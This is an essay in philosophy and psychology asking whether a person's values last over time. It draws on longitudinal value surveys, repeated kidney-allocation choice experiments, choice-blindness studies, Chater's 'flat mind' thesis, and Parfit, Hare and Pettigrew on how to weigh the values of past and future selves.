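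If Strawson's report is accurate, a person can value things without experiencing them as part of a story. The report also casts doubt on Frankfurt's claim that a person who cares must think of herself as having a future, although Frankfurt could reply that knowing one will be alive next week is enough. It is much weaker evidence against the view that values are lasting dispositions. Strawson points out that a musician's practice shapes her playing whether or not she remembers the practice sessions. He says much the same of friendship, which shows in how someone behaves now and needn't involve fondness for shared memories. On this account, a friend's loyalty can last without her feeling that it does.

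A stronger case comes from a letter that Ed Jesudason, who works for the health service in Edinburgh, wrote in response to Nagel's review. He mentions people who survive a cardiac arrest with memory loss so severe that they lose their ties to their past and future. Their present still contains good things, including relationships. A woman in this condition may have no plans and be unable to say what she did yesterday, but if her face brightens whenever her daughter comes in, something in her has lasted from one visit to the next. It would be harsh to say she values nothing just because she can't make policies.

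### Does it matter that the plan was mine?

Even if Ruth's values last, she may not have any reason to act today on what she valued yesterday. Brian Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) that what it is rational for a person to think at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time. On this view, her earlier and later selves have no special authority and matter to her as other people do, as sources of evidence.

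Part of Hedden's case relies on puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans Ruth, destroys her body and builds two exact copies, one in Leeds and one in Perth. Both women remember her childhood. Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth is now both of them, one of them or neither. A common rule about belief, conditionalisation, requires a person's confidence now to fit her earlier confidence together with what she has learned since. The rule ties the woman in Leeds to Ruth's earlier opinions about the weather only if she is Ruth. But it seems absurd that she should have to solve a metaphysical puzzle before she can decide how likely it is to rain. What she ought to believe surely depends on her evidence, which is the same whether or not she is Ruth. Hedden therefore proposes replacing the rule with one about present evidence.

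He also relies on a modest form of internalism, the view that how rational a person is depends on how things are from her own perspective. If Ruth has completely forgotten an opinion she held ten years ago, it is not part of her perspective now. She should defer to her future opinions only insofar as she expects to be better informed, just as she would defer to an expert.

Hedden's paper mainly concerns belief, but the same reasoning applies to plans. If the woman in Leeds fancies lamb, it seems odd to say she is being inconsistent only if she is really Ruth. On Hedden's approach, Ruth's old policy is at most advice from someone who knew her tastes very well. Bratman's policies would then lose some of their authority, but this wouldn't show that they don't last. The woman in Leeds has Ruth's dispositions, including a readiness to feel guilty about lamb, and Hedden can count these among her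 present states.

Abelard Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), defends norms that apply across time. In ordinary life we criticise people for the combinations of attitudes they have at a moment, but also for how they form, reconsider and revise their attitudes. Suppose someone changes her mind about eating meat every ten minutes all day. Her beliefs, wishes and intentions may fit together perfectly at each moment, so a critic who looked only at single moments would find nothing wrong, but something has clearly gone wrong with how she is making up her mind.

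A defender of Hedden's view could answer that her day is unfortunate but not irrational, or that at some moment she must notice what she is doing and have reason to stop. The second answer covers many real cases, but it fails if she forgets each change as soon as she makes it. The puzzle about the copies is also less damaging than it looks, because a norm about reasoning doesn't have to mention personal identity. It could apply to any mind continuing a train of thought, whoever began it. Both the woman in Leeds and the woman in Perth would then have to keep Ruth's policy until they found a good reason to reconsider it, and neither would need to know which of them was Ruth.

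### A marathon in October

Suppose that in January Ruth promises her brother that she will train with him for a marathon in October. When her alarm goes off at half past five on a wet morning in March, she feels no enthusiasm. At that moment, does she value running the marathon?

An account that includes only valence can explain why she gets up. Suppose her warm bed scores 3 and a run in the rain scores −2. If she stays in bed, she will have to send her brother an excuse, and the thought of that scores −6. Staying in bed then totals −3, which is worse than −2, so she runs. But the −6 could come from her promise or from fear of her brother's temper. We could tell which by changing the circumstances. If he breaks his ankle, asks her to run the race for both of them and never checks whether she trains, only the promise will still give her a reason to train.

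Supporters of the slice-in-time view can try to compromise by saying that at half past five Ruth's mind contains not only a set of scores but also an intention to keep training until October, as she promised in January. The intention exists at that moment, but it concerns a period of nine months. This gives Frankfurt and Bratman much of what they asked for without requiring any state to last. It also fits Nagel's reaction to what Scheffler calls "temporal dissonance", the difficulty of seeing our lives as extended in time when we are confined to the present. Nagel isn't troubled by it, because our present emotions and attitudes already connect us to our past and future.

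To see how far the compromise goes, imagine that during the night a machine built an exact copy of Ruth, asleep in an identical bed, and left the original where she was. When the alarm rings at half past five, the copy has the same intention, seems to remember making the promise, and groans and looks for her trainers just as Ruth does. A description of that moment is therefore enough to explain the next half hour. But Ruth has been committed to this marathon since January, while the copy has had her intention for a few hours at most. Since the two women are exactly alike when the alarm rings, a description of that moment can't include how long each has held the commitment.

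Suppose that Ruth loses every trace of the promise each night and, by coincidence, makes up the same promise each morning. Every day she has an intention about January and October. But nobody would say that one commitment had lasted through the spring, because Monday's intention played no part in producing Tuesday's. Ordinarily, on Tuesday Ruth intends to run because she already intended to on Monday, and something in her brain kept the intention overnight.

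So the compromise preserves the slice-in-time view as a description of what moves Ruth on a given morning. To describe her whole spring, its defenders would also have to say how each morning's intention depends on the one before. They would then have described a lasting commitment, even if they would rather call it a series. They could still insist that the commitment is nothing more than the connected mornings, but a defender of lasting values can accept that.

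Ruth can turn off the alarm and go back to sleep without ending her commitment. On Frankfurt's account she would feel that she had let something slip, and on Bratman's she would have failed to carry out a plan she still had. If she missed thirty runs and had no regrets, we would say she had given up, though perhaps not on any particular morning.

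## How steady are people's values when researchers measure them?

Ruth's promise to her brother lasts because something in her brain carries it from one day to the next. To find out whether most people's values last like that, and for how long, psychologists have usually given people the same questionnaire several years apart. Others have asked people the same moral question ten times in two weeks, or secretly altered their answers to see whether they would notice.

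Most long-run studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that people everywhere share ten basic values but differ in how important they find each one. The ten fall into four groups. Self-transcendence is concern for other people and for nature, and self-enhancement is the pursuit of achievement and power. Openness to change includes independence, excitement and pleasure. Conservation means security, conformity and tradition, not protecting the environment. These values are much broader than Ruth's vegetarianism. Her concern for pigs would probably raise her self-transcendence score a little, and her liking for lamb would hardly affect her scores.

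### Keeping one's place and moving together

Researchers use "stable" in two main senses. The first is rank-order stability, the extent to which people keep their places relative to one another. Researchers express it as a correlation between earlier and later scores, where 1 means that the earlier scores predict the later ones perfectly and 0 means that they don't help predict them. The second is little or no mean-level change, which is the difference between the group's average scores at two times.

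Suppose Ruth and three people she knows rate the importance of protecting nature, and rate it again ten years later. The table gives two invented outcomes.

| | First survey | Ten years later, if everyone shifts | Ten years later, if people trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Brother | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Friend | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ruth | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with first survey | | 1 | 0 |

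If everyone shifts by the same amount, the correlation is perfect although all four people have changed. If they trade scores, the average stays the same, but we can no longer guess from the first survey who cares most about nature. So the same four people can look steady or fickle depending on which figure a researcher reports.

Most real correlations lie in between. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.7 means two people picked at random have about a 75% chance of keeping their order, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 67%.

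Neither figure measures how Ruth ranks her own values. She could keep the same rank among her friends on each of the ten values even if all of them, Ruth included, came to care more about security than about adventure. The ranking test from the first section requires correlating each person's own list of priorities at one time with their list at another, which few researchers do.

### What the long-run studies found

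In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) gave 270 people in their twenties the same questionnaire three times, four years apart. The rank-order correlations for the ten values averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important, achievement became less important, and openness to change stayed the same. For three quarters of the participants, the correlation between their earlier and later priorities was above 0.45 over the first interval and above 0.61 over the second, while the remaining quarter reordered their priorities a good deal.

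Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, studied 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years. They describe people's priorities as "highly stable", except for conservation values among women, which were most stable at 50 and less so afterwards. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, summarise the same results as "moderate stability". They also report that the New Zealanders became, on average, less conservative and less open to change over the three years.

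*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German surveys that each ran for at least 18 years. One followed activists and sympathisers of the peace movement, with 242 people in the main analysis. They answered every three and a half years from 1999 to 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. Correlations between one round and the next ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. The other survey covered the general population from 1990 to 2016 and included 7,833 people born at about the same time as the activists, though only about a fifth of them gave answers spanning the whole period. Its correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.72. The lowest was for self-transcendence between 1995 and 2004, when participants went from about 26 to 35 and many must have started careers and families. The highest was for conservation between 2012 and 2016, when they were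 in their forties.

Average ratings also changed. The activists' rating of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, about 40% of the typical spread among the activists at the start. Their rating of openness fell from 4.76 to 4.58 in their thirties and returned to 4.76 in their forties. In the general population, openness and self-enhancement fell. Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that adults' values keep changing, but more slowly than young people's.

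That is a fair reading of the averages, but half a point in eighteen years is a small change. The label "conservation" can also mislead, because in the survey of the general population it covered only two questions, about the importance of a happy partnership and of having children. Unsurprisingly, people rate these higher at 45 than at 21, which doesn't necessarily mean they have become attached to tradition.

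Younger people seem to change more. For *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) questioned 465 high-school students four times over three years. On average, power over other people and concern for nature both became more important to the students, although these values conflict in Schwartz's theory. Changes within individuals usually fit the theory better. *The Structure of Value Change* (Bardi and colleagues, 2009) reports four studies in different countries, which found that when one value becomes more important to someone, the values that conflict with it tend to become less important. Careless answering alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

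### How much of the change is noise?

A correlation of 0.6 is possible even if nobody's values changed, because people misread questions, get tired, or tick a 5 when they might as well have ticked a 4. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of 0.75 between value questionnaires taken six weeks apart. If hardly anyone's values change in six weeks, 0.75 is roughly the highest correlation we can expect from such a questionnaire. We can then estimate how stable the values themselves are by dividing the observed correlation by 0.75, so 0.6 becomes 0.8. By this standard, the correlations of 0.69 and 0.77 that Vecchione and Schwartz found over four years imply almost no real change in people's relative positions. But Smallenbroek and Stanciu also cite an average of only 0.56 over one to two years, so the results must depend a good deal on the questionnaire and the participants.

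The German activists allow a better test because they answered six times. Successive surveys correlated at about 0.6. If their values drifted, with each survey depending only on the one before it, the correlation would fall to 0.36 over two intervals and 0.08 over all five. The average across the fifteen pairs of surveys would be about 0.36. If instead each person had a lasting level and her answers fluctuated around it, any two surveys would correlate at about 0.6, however far apart they were.

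Smallenbroek and colleagues report the intraclass correlation, which is close to the average correlation between any two surveys. It was between 0.55 and 0.58 for the four groups of values, much nearer to 0.6 than to 0.36. A little over 40% of the variation lay within individuals, but steady trends in each person's values accounted for only about 3% to 5.5% of the total. Most of the movement must therefore have been up and down around a level that differed from person to person and lasted for eighteen years. I find this stronger evidence for persistent values than any single correlation.

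But it comes from people who answered questions for a peace study for eighteen years, and they are probably steadier than most. In the general population the intraclass correlation was lower, between 0.45 and 0.50. Smallenbroek and Stanciu raise a similar worry about an earlier Dutch study that used only the 1,599 people who had answered every time. They analyzed data from 10,860 Dutch adults over eleven years, including those who dropped out or joined late, and found that values kept changing until late adulthood, with larger changes among the young.

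### How people see their own changes

Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, found that people see their own values as changing. In four studies, 934 people, mostly students in the first three and members of the British public in the fourth, rated how important various values had been to them in the past, were now, and would be in the future. They thought their values had changed more in the past than they would in the future. If people create lasting values by putting a label on their past, as Worley suspects, we might expect them to describe their values as constant instead. People can apparently treat moral values as the core of a person, as the true-self studies found, without believing that these values stay the same.

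Participants weren't very accurate about the changes. Those under 35 expected to care more and more about both other people and their own success. When researchers follow people over time, those two concerns usually move in opposite directions. Only the older participants expected one to rise as the other fell.

Foad and colleagues also found that people's ratings of their present values can depend on what else is on the page. They randomly assigned 92 students to rate their values either in the present only or in the past, present and future side by side. On a scale from −1 to 7, students who saw only the present rated openness 4.03 on average, while those who saw all three columns rated it 5.02 for the present. That difference of about a point is roughly twice the largest shift the German activists showed over eighteen years on a scale of the same length. The other three groups of values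 showed no reliable difference in these raw ratings, so we shouldn't make too much of the result. But if two extra columns can change a rating this much, a change in someone's answer is weak evidence that her values have changed.

### The same patients, ten times over

Questionnaires about broad values leave people free to interpret "equality" or "success" differently each time. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) instead asked participants to read descriptions of two imaginary kidney patients and decide who should get the only available kidney. Participants could attend up to ten sessions in two weeks. Each session had sixty pairs of patients, and six of the pairs were shown repeatedly. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the facts so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs.

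In one of these pairs, Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, has two elderly dependants, has waited five years and could work ten hours a week afterwards. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependant, has waited seven years and could work thirty hours, but is overweight. About 63% of the answers favoured A.

For each person and each pair, Boerstler and colleagues worked out how often the person gave their own most common answer. In the second study, with 82 participants, the average was at least 99% for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for the three controversial pairs. Twenty coin tosses would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up a little more often. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time. In the second study, a window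 asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases, so misclicks don't explain these departures.

The measure makes people look steadier than they are. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, two of her answers picked at random will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). For these pairs, a single survey used to set medical policy has roughly a one-in-seven chance of recording an answer other than her usual one.

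In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with more people and described each patient in more detail, using eight features that included past crimes and drinking. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, held about two days apart. On average, these 404 changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The people who dropped out or failed the attention checks were probably less careful, so the true rates may be higher.

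In both experiments, people changed their minds mostly about the pairs they found difficult. This is what we would expect if their values were constant. Keswani and colleagues use a standard model in which a person gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features for each patient, and compares the totals. If D is A's total minus B's, the chance that she picks A is given by

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = D

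Suppose her weights never change. She picks A 99.3% of the time when D is 5, 86% when it is 1.8, and only 55% when it is 0.2. The same weights can therefore produce both of the figures that Boerstler and colleagues found, because the two patients in the controversial pairs are nearly tied, and a small random variation in her judgment can change which one she picks.

Constant weights don't explain everything, however. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person would choose the same patient. The further apart the sessions were, the less the models agreed. If the weights and the noise had stayed the same, the models would have disagreed as often after eight days as after two. The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.12, but it suggests that some people were changing how they decided. Many of the steadier participants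 came to rely more on the few features they cared about most. They may have worked out what they thought or become bored.

The researchers also trained programs to predict each person's choices. They compared the 147 people who were steady in both their repeated answers and their fitted models with the 153 who were unsteady in both. A small neural network trained on a person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's answers together, did worse than the small network for all groups, but the gap was only 5 points. For the unsteady group, predictions also got worse as more questions passed since training, in three of the four comparisons. Random answering alone wouldn't explain this decline, because random answers don't become harder to predict over time.

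### Are people making up their answers?

So far we have assumed that people have some weights, even if they apply them inconsistently. They may instead have nothing definite in mind until someone asks, and then put together an answer from whatever comes to mind.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that the amounts people will pay can be arbitrary yet consistent with one another. They showed business students six products, such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price, said whether she would pay it for each product, and then stated the most she would pay. Although the numbers had nothing to do with the products, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16.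 Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine.

Later researchers have usually found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. When Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, they got a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. In a meta-analysis, Lunzheng Li and colleagues (2021) found a moderate average effect on prices, with large differences between studies. So arbitrary numbers can probably influence what people say they would pay, but not reliably.

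Even if we accept the original result in full, it concerns prices. The random number changed how many dollars the students attached to the keyboard, but they kept ranking it above the trackball. That is unsurprising if they had a fairly steady preference between products and little idea what a cordless keyboard costs. Similarly, someone can love her dog for fifteen years without knowing what price to put on it.

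A Swedish experiment comes closer to values. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people in a park a survey on a clipboard and asked them to mark how far they agreed with a series of moral statements. One statement was that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. When people turned the page, a patch of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed new versions underneath. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", but their marks had not moved, so they now seemed to hold the opposite view. The researchers then asked them to explain some of their answers.

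Sixty-nine percent of participants failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The participants were ordinary adults discussing subjects in the news, and their arguments were often coherent.

This result has held up better than the one about prices, though it has limits. Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017) ran a version with political statements in Argentina. People accepted many of the altered answers, but rarely accepted changes to answers they had given confidently and with strong agreement. They were also less confident in altered answers even when they didn't report anything wrong, so some trace of the first answer remained. The manipulation didn't change how they intended to vote, although an earlier Swedish study had found such a change. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that altering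 people's political answers could shift what they said a week later, especially if they had argued for the altered answers. People may sometimes make up an opinion on the spot and then keep it.

People also have fairly good reason to believe an answer on a form in their own handwriting, even when it is false. If Ruth found a note in her writing that said "allergic to walnuts", she might well start explaining when her allergy began. That would show she trusts her notes more than she should. Someone who defends a false answer on a form may be making the same mistake, which is little evidence about whether they have lasting values.

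### Nick Chater's flat mind

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at the University of Warwick, uses experiments like these to support a much stronger conclusion. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and values that they consult when they act, and that they improvise each thought when they need it.

1. If people had such a store, their answers and explanations would mostly agree, however we put the question.
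2. In fact, people contradict themselves, respond to irrelevant details, and fluently defend choices they never made.
3. We can explain the feeling that the store exists without assuming that it does. When we look at a room, we seem to see all of it in sharp detail. At any moment the eyes take in only a small part sharply, but the detail is there whenever we look for it. Similarly, an opinion is there whenever we ask ourselves for one, so we assume it was there before.
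4. So the store is an illusion, and the brain produces values in the moment as it produces the rest of its thoughts.

On this view, there is no fact about what Ruth really values underneath her cravings and excuses, just as a character in a novel has no blood type if the author never gave them one.

Chater explains the consistency of someone's character by precedent. Each time Ruth has to choose, her brain adapts what she thought and did in similar cases, and her new choice becomes a precedent for the next one. This makes his view more plausible, but it also supports most of his opponents' case. If traces of past dinners stay in Ruth's memory and regularly lead her to refuse meat, she has a lasting disposition. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that having an attitude is just being disposed to act, feel and think in the ways typical of it, which doesn't require a sentence about pigs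 to be stored in the brain. Similarly, a country can have the same law against theft for centuries even if its judges reason from earlier cases and nobody has ever written the law down. Even the rats that suddenly wanted salt could improvise only because they remembered which lever went with it.

Chater could answer that precedents are too inconsistent to count as values, because they conflict and which of them comes to mind depends on details such as the weather or the wording of a menu. That may be true of many of our opinions, but inconsistency is a matter of degree, and the kidney experiments give some idea of how large it is. When one patient was clearly the better candidate, people gave the same answer more than 99 times in 100 over two weeks, even though they judged new pairs in between and had no obvious way to spot the repeated ones. If they improvised each answer, they must have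 drawn on something that hardly changed.

The first step of the argument also assumes that people can identify their stored values by introspection. Ruth may be disposed to avoid cruelty and still give a silly explanation when somebody asks why. Hume's search for a lasting self relied on a similar assumption. People can't explain how they balance on a bicycle either, and they sometimes confidently defend a wrong theory of it.

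I think Chater's argument holds up only as a warning that a lasting value may leave specific questions unanswered. Ruth may have a lasting concern for animals but no existing view on oysters, robot dogs or how many mice a field of wheat is worth. If we press her, she will come up with one, and she may sincerely believe she has always held it.

### The same person or the same surroundings?

Answers invented afresh each time might still agree after eighteen years if people's surroundings stayed the same, so the long-run correlations may not refute Chater. Suppose Ruth's answers depend entirely on what is around her. At 30 she lives with a vegetarian and her friends talk about farming. She thinks of them when she fills in a questionnaire, and rates the welfare of animals highly. At 40 she has the same flatmate and friends, so she gives much the same answer. Her neighbour, a butcher's son in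 a house full of hunting prints, gives a low rating both times. We would find a high correlation between the earlier and later ratings even though neither of them had kept any values of their own.

Much of the evidence fits this story about as well as it fits lasting dispositions. In Germany, correlations were generally lower among people in their twenties than among those in their forties. That could be because values settle with age, or because people's jobs, homes and marriages become more stable. Smallenbroek and Stanciu list events that researchers have linked to changes in values, including migration, having children, terrorist attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. These events change people's surroundings and may also change their dispositions.

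To settle this, researchers would have to move people out of their usual surroundings rather than just run the same surveys for longer. They would have to choose who moves by lottery, because people who choose to move already differ from those who stay. For example, 2,000 newly qualified nurses could join a programme that randomly assigns half of them to stay where they are and half to spend two years in one of twenty distant towns before coming home.

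Before the draw, the nurses answer a value questionnaire twice, a few weeks apart, which shows how noisy their answers are. They also make choices that cost them money, such as how much of their fee to give to an animal charity. They repeat this in the first week after the move, every few months for the next two years, and again after they return. They always answer in a plain room in the local hospital, so that something like a poster in the kitchen doesn't influence the results.

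Suppose the correlation between answers before the draw and two years later is 0.7 for those who stayed. For those who moved, we would subtract the average of each town's newcomers to remove any general effect of living in a farming town. The movers' correlation should then be nearly as high if lasting dispositions explain the 0.7, and close to zero if surroundings explain it. A value in between, say 0.45, would suggest that both matter and give a rough idea of how much.

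The first week's answers matter because people rebuild their surroundings. A vegetarian who moves to a cattle town may find the only three other vegetarians within a month and put up a new poster. After two years, her answers would match those she gave before the move, but her surroundings would also resemble her old ones. She had to look for those three people, though, and in the first week she hasn't found them yet, so her answers then are better evidence of whether her values last without their support.

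Suppose she cares less about animals while she lives in the cattle town. If her old answers come back as soon as she returns home, the town had changed only her reactions. If they take a year to come back, or never do, the town had changed something in her that lasted after she left.

The result couldn't fully support the view that there are only momentary reactions. Even if surroundings explained everything, the nurses would still need a lasting tendency to react to the same town in the same way in March and in November. But they would all share that tendency, so it couldn't explain why Ruth and the butcher's son differ.

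A high correlation wouldn't show that the same value had lasted, either. Ruth would have scored much the same on "avoids meat" at 20, 30 and 40, although her reasons changed. To detect that change, the researchers would need to add questions that people with different reasons would answer differently. They could offer the nurses a free lunch of meat grown from cells, tell half that it was bad for the heart and the other half that it was good for the heart, and see who ate it.

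## When a person's values change, which ones count?

Even if the nurses' experiment recorded every change in what they cared about, they would still have to decide which values to act on. A nurse might learn the exact month in her second year when she lost interest in animals, but not whether she should keep donating to an animal charity she had once meant to support for life.

Ruth could face the same decision. Suppose at 30 she arranges a monthly payment to a sanctuary for old pigs, and at 55 she notices that the pigs no longer seem to matter to her. If her concern has lasted and only the feelings have faded, she would neglect something she still values by cancelling. If there are only momentary evaluations, it is unclear why finding the sanctuary good at 30 should bind her at 55, when she no longer does. It is just as unclear why she should save at 55 for the garden she expects to want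 at 70. Yet most people feel sure they should save for old age, and much less sure they owe anything to what they wanted when they were young.

### Desires that have gone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that for fifty years his strongest desires are for Venice to survive and for him to help save it. He pays regularly into a fund for the city. Then, with only a few years left to live, he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. Does he have any reason to keep paying?

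On one theory of self-interest, each person should do whatever best fulfils her desires over her whole life, whenever she has them. Suppose we multiply the strength of each desire by the number of years it lasts. His concern for Venice, at a strength of 8 for fifty years, scores 400. His new passion, at a strength of 10 for five years, scores 50. He should therefore go on giving money to a city that he doesn't care about and never will again, which is hard to believe.

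A desire may stop counting once it has gone if it was conditional on its own survival. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises, for example, may want to only if she still feels like it by then. But many desires don't have this condition. Parfit describes meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions and coming to want her to succeed. He knows that the wish will fade after the journey, but he wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares.

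A defender of the theory could say instead that the man has changed his mind about what is worth wanting, and that nobody has to serve an ideal they now reject. That seems right, but the same reasoning applies to ideals a person doesn't hold yet. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel: a young man who values sex, risk and spontaneity expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he had to give those future values equal weight, he might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass him in middle age, even though he now finds the values that would make him embarrassed contemptible. Parfit thinks this would be irrational, because when our reasons depend on values or ideals, we have to give priority to the ones we accept now.

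People can also lose a desire without changing their minds about what is worthwhile. From age 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, even if he later came to want something else. After losing the desire, he still thought poetry worthwhile, but he found it hard to believe that his old desire gave him a strong reason to write poems. This is a problem for the self-interest theory, which gives weight to future desires. If a desire can lose its weight because he no longer has it, it is unclear why a desire he doesn't have yet should have any. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the case to an AI assistant that could change what he wants.

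Even if present values take priority, Ruth can act on a lasting value simply because she still has it. So it matters in practice whether her concern for pigs survives at 55 as a disposition she seldom feels. If it does, she has a present reason to keep paying the sanctuary. If it doesn't, even someone who believes in lasting values can accept her cancelling, because nobody claims that all values last.

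Ruth's present judgement also affects which of her past and future selves she trusts. If she expects to be wiser at 70, and knows what she will think then, she has in effect already changed her mind. If she thinks age has made her callous, she still believes what she used to believe, even if she cares less. As an example of judgement getting worse with age, Parfit mentions the many poets who choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected work.

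### The Russian and his wife

A past wish seems to have more authority if the person took steps to protect it. Parfit imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

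We can usually release someone from a promise she made to us. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary, and then orders a retreat. The troops should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold, but the Russian is thinking clearly. If his wife still feels bound, Parfit argues, she must believe that in some sense she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married.

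Parfit gives an earlier version of the case in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), where he speaks of a person's "successive selves". Memories, intentions and character traits connect the parts of a life, strongly or weakly. Where the connections are weak, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians distinguish Anglo-Saxon from medieval England without thinking that one country suddenly vanished.

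This example supports the slice-in-time view less than it seems to, because it depends on values that persist for a good while and then stop. The young man's self lasted for years, and his wife could be loyal to it because his ideals stayed much the same from week to week. If there were only moments, the man who asked for the promise would no longer exist by the time he finished asking. His wife would have no more reason to see a new self in him in middle age than the next day.

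The more sharply we separate the younger man from the older one to explain the wife's loyalty, the more the document looks like one man disposing of another's property rather than self-control. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a more ordinary case with the same problem. Fernando can make an irreversible decision to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He wants to do this now, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. The older Fernando will have to live on that pension, and he might reasonably question whether his younger self had the right to give part of it away.

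### Now for now, now for then

R. M. Hare, a moral philosopher, classified preferences by when a person has them and what time they are about. At 30, Ruth wants lentils tonight, which is a now-for-now preference. She also wants never to be served meat if she ends up in a nursing home, which is a now-for-then preference. At 80, she may want the beef stew that everyone else is eating. From the standpoint of age 30, that is a then-for-then preference, and it conflicts with her now-for-then preference.

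Under Hare's rule, she would get the stew. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, quotes Hare's requirement that we should always have an overriding preference for satisfying our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible. The preferences we have at a given time then decide what should happen to us at that time. By the same rule, Fernando should not sign, as far as his own preferences go.

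Hajdin remarks that this requirement can easily seem ad hoc. It is also odd because the overriding preference that Hare wants Ruth to have at 30 is partly about satisfying her wishes at 80, so it is itself a now-for-then preference. Hare needs to explain why he allows one preference of this kind to override all the others.

Genuine now-for-then preferences are probably common, which makes them harder to dismiss. Hajdin considers the possibility that they are extremely rare, and that people who seem to have them are expressing something else. Perhaps Ruth just dislikes picturing herself with a plate of beef. We could ask whether she would still sign the instructions if she knew she would forget them as soon as she put down the pen. If she would, her preference is about what happens when she is 80. Similarly, many people would surely arrange to provide for their children after their death even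 if they knew they would immediately forget having done so.

### An average over a lifetime

Pettigrew tries to take account of what a person values at different times in her life, rather than choosing one time and ignoring the rest. At each time, she has a local utility function, which scores outcomes by what she values then. To make a decision, she takes a weighted average of these scores, called her global utility. In a project summary published by the University of Bristol, he compares this with combining the judgements of many climate scientists into a single view of future sea levels.

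With three times, the global utility of an option a is

G(a) = α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + α₃U₃(a)

where U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the local utilities, and the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

One of his examples is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job would suit her current values, while police work would frustrate her because it leaves so little room for self-direction. But people often take on values that suit their jobs, and she expects that a police career would make her value conformity more. The numbers in the table are invented.

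| | Now | In 5 years | In 15 years | Average with equal weights | Average with half the weight on now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Police officer | 3 | 7 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

Aneri should join the police if all three times count equally, and the council if the present counts for half and each later time for a quarter, as in the last column. If the two later times have equal weight, the choice switches when the present has 40% of the weight.

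So far we have assumed that police work is certain to change her. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it won't, and that she will go on scoring it at 3. With equal weights, its expected score is 0.6 × 6.33 + 0.4 × 3 = 5, so the council scores higher. She would need to be more than 90% sure of changing for the police to score higher. Pettigrew takes these probabilities from her present beliefs alone. All her selves want true beliefs, so none of them can complain if she relies on the best evidence she has now, whereas a self could complain if she ignored its values.

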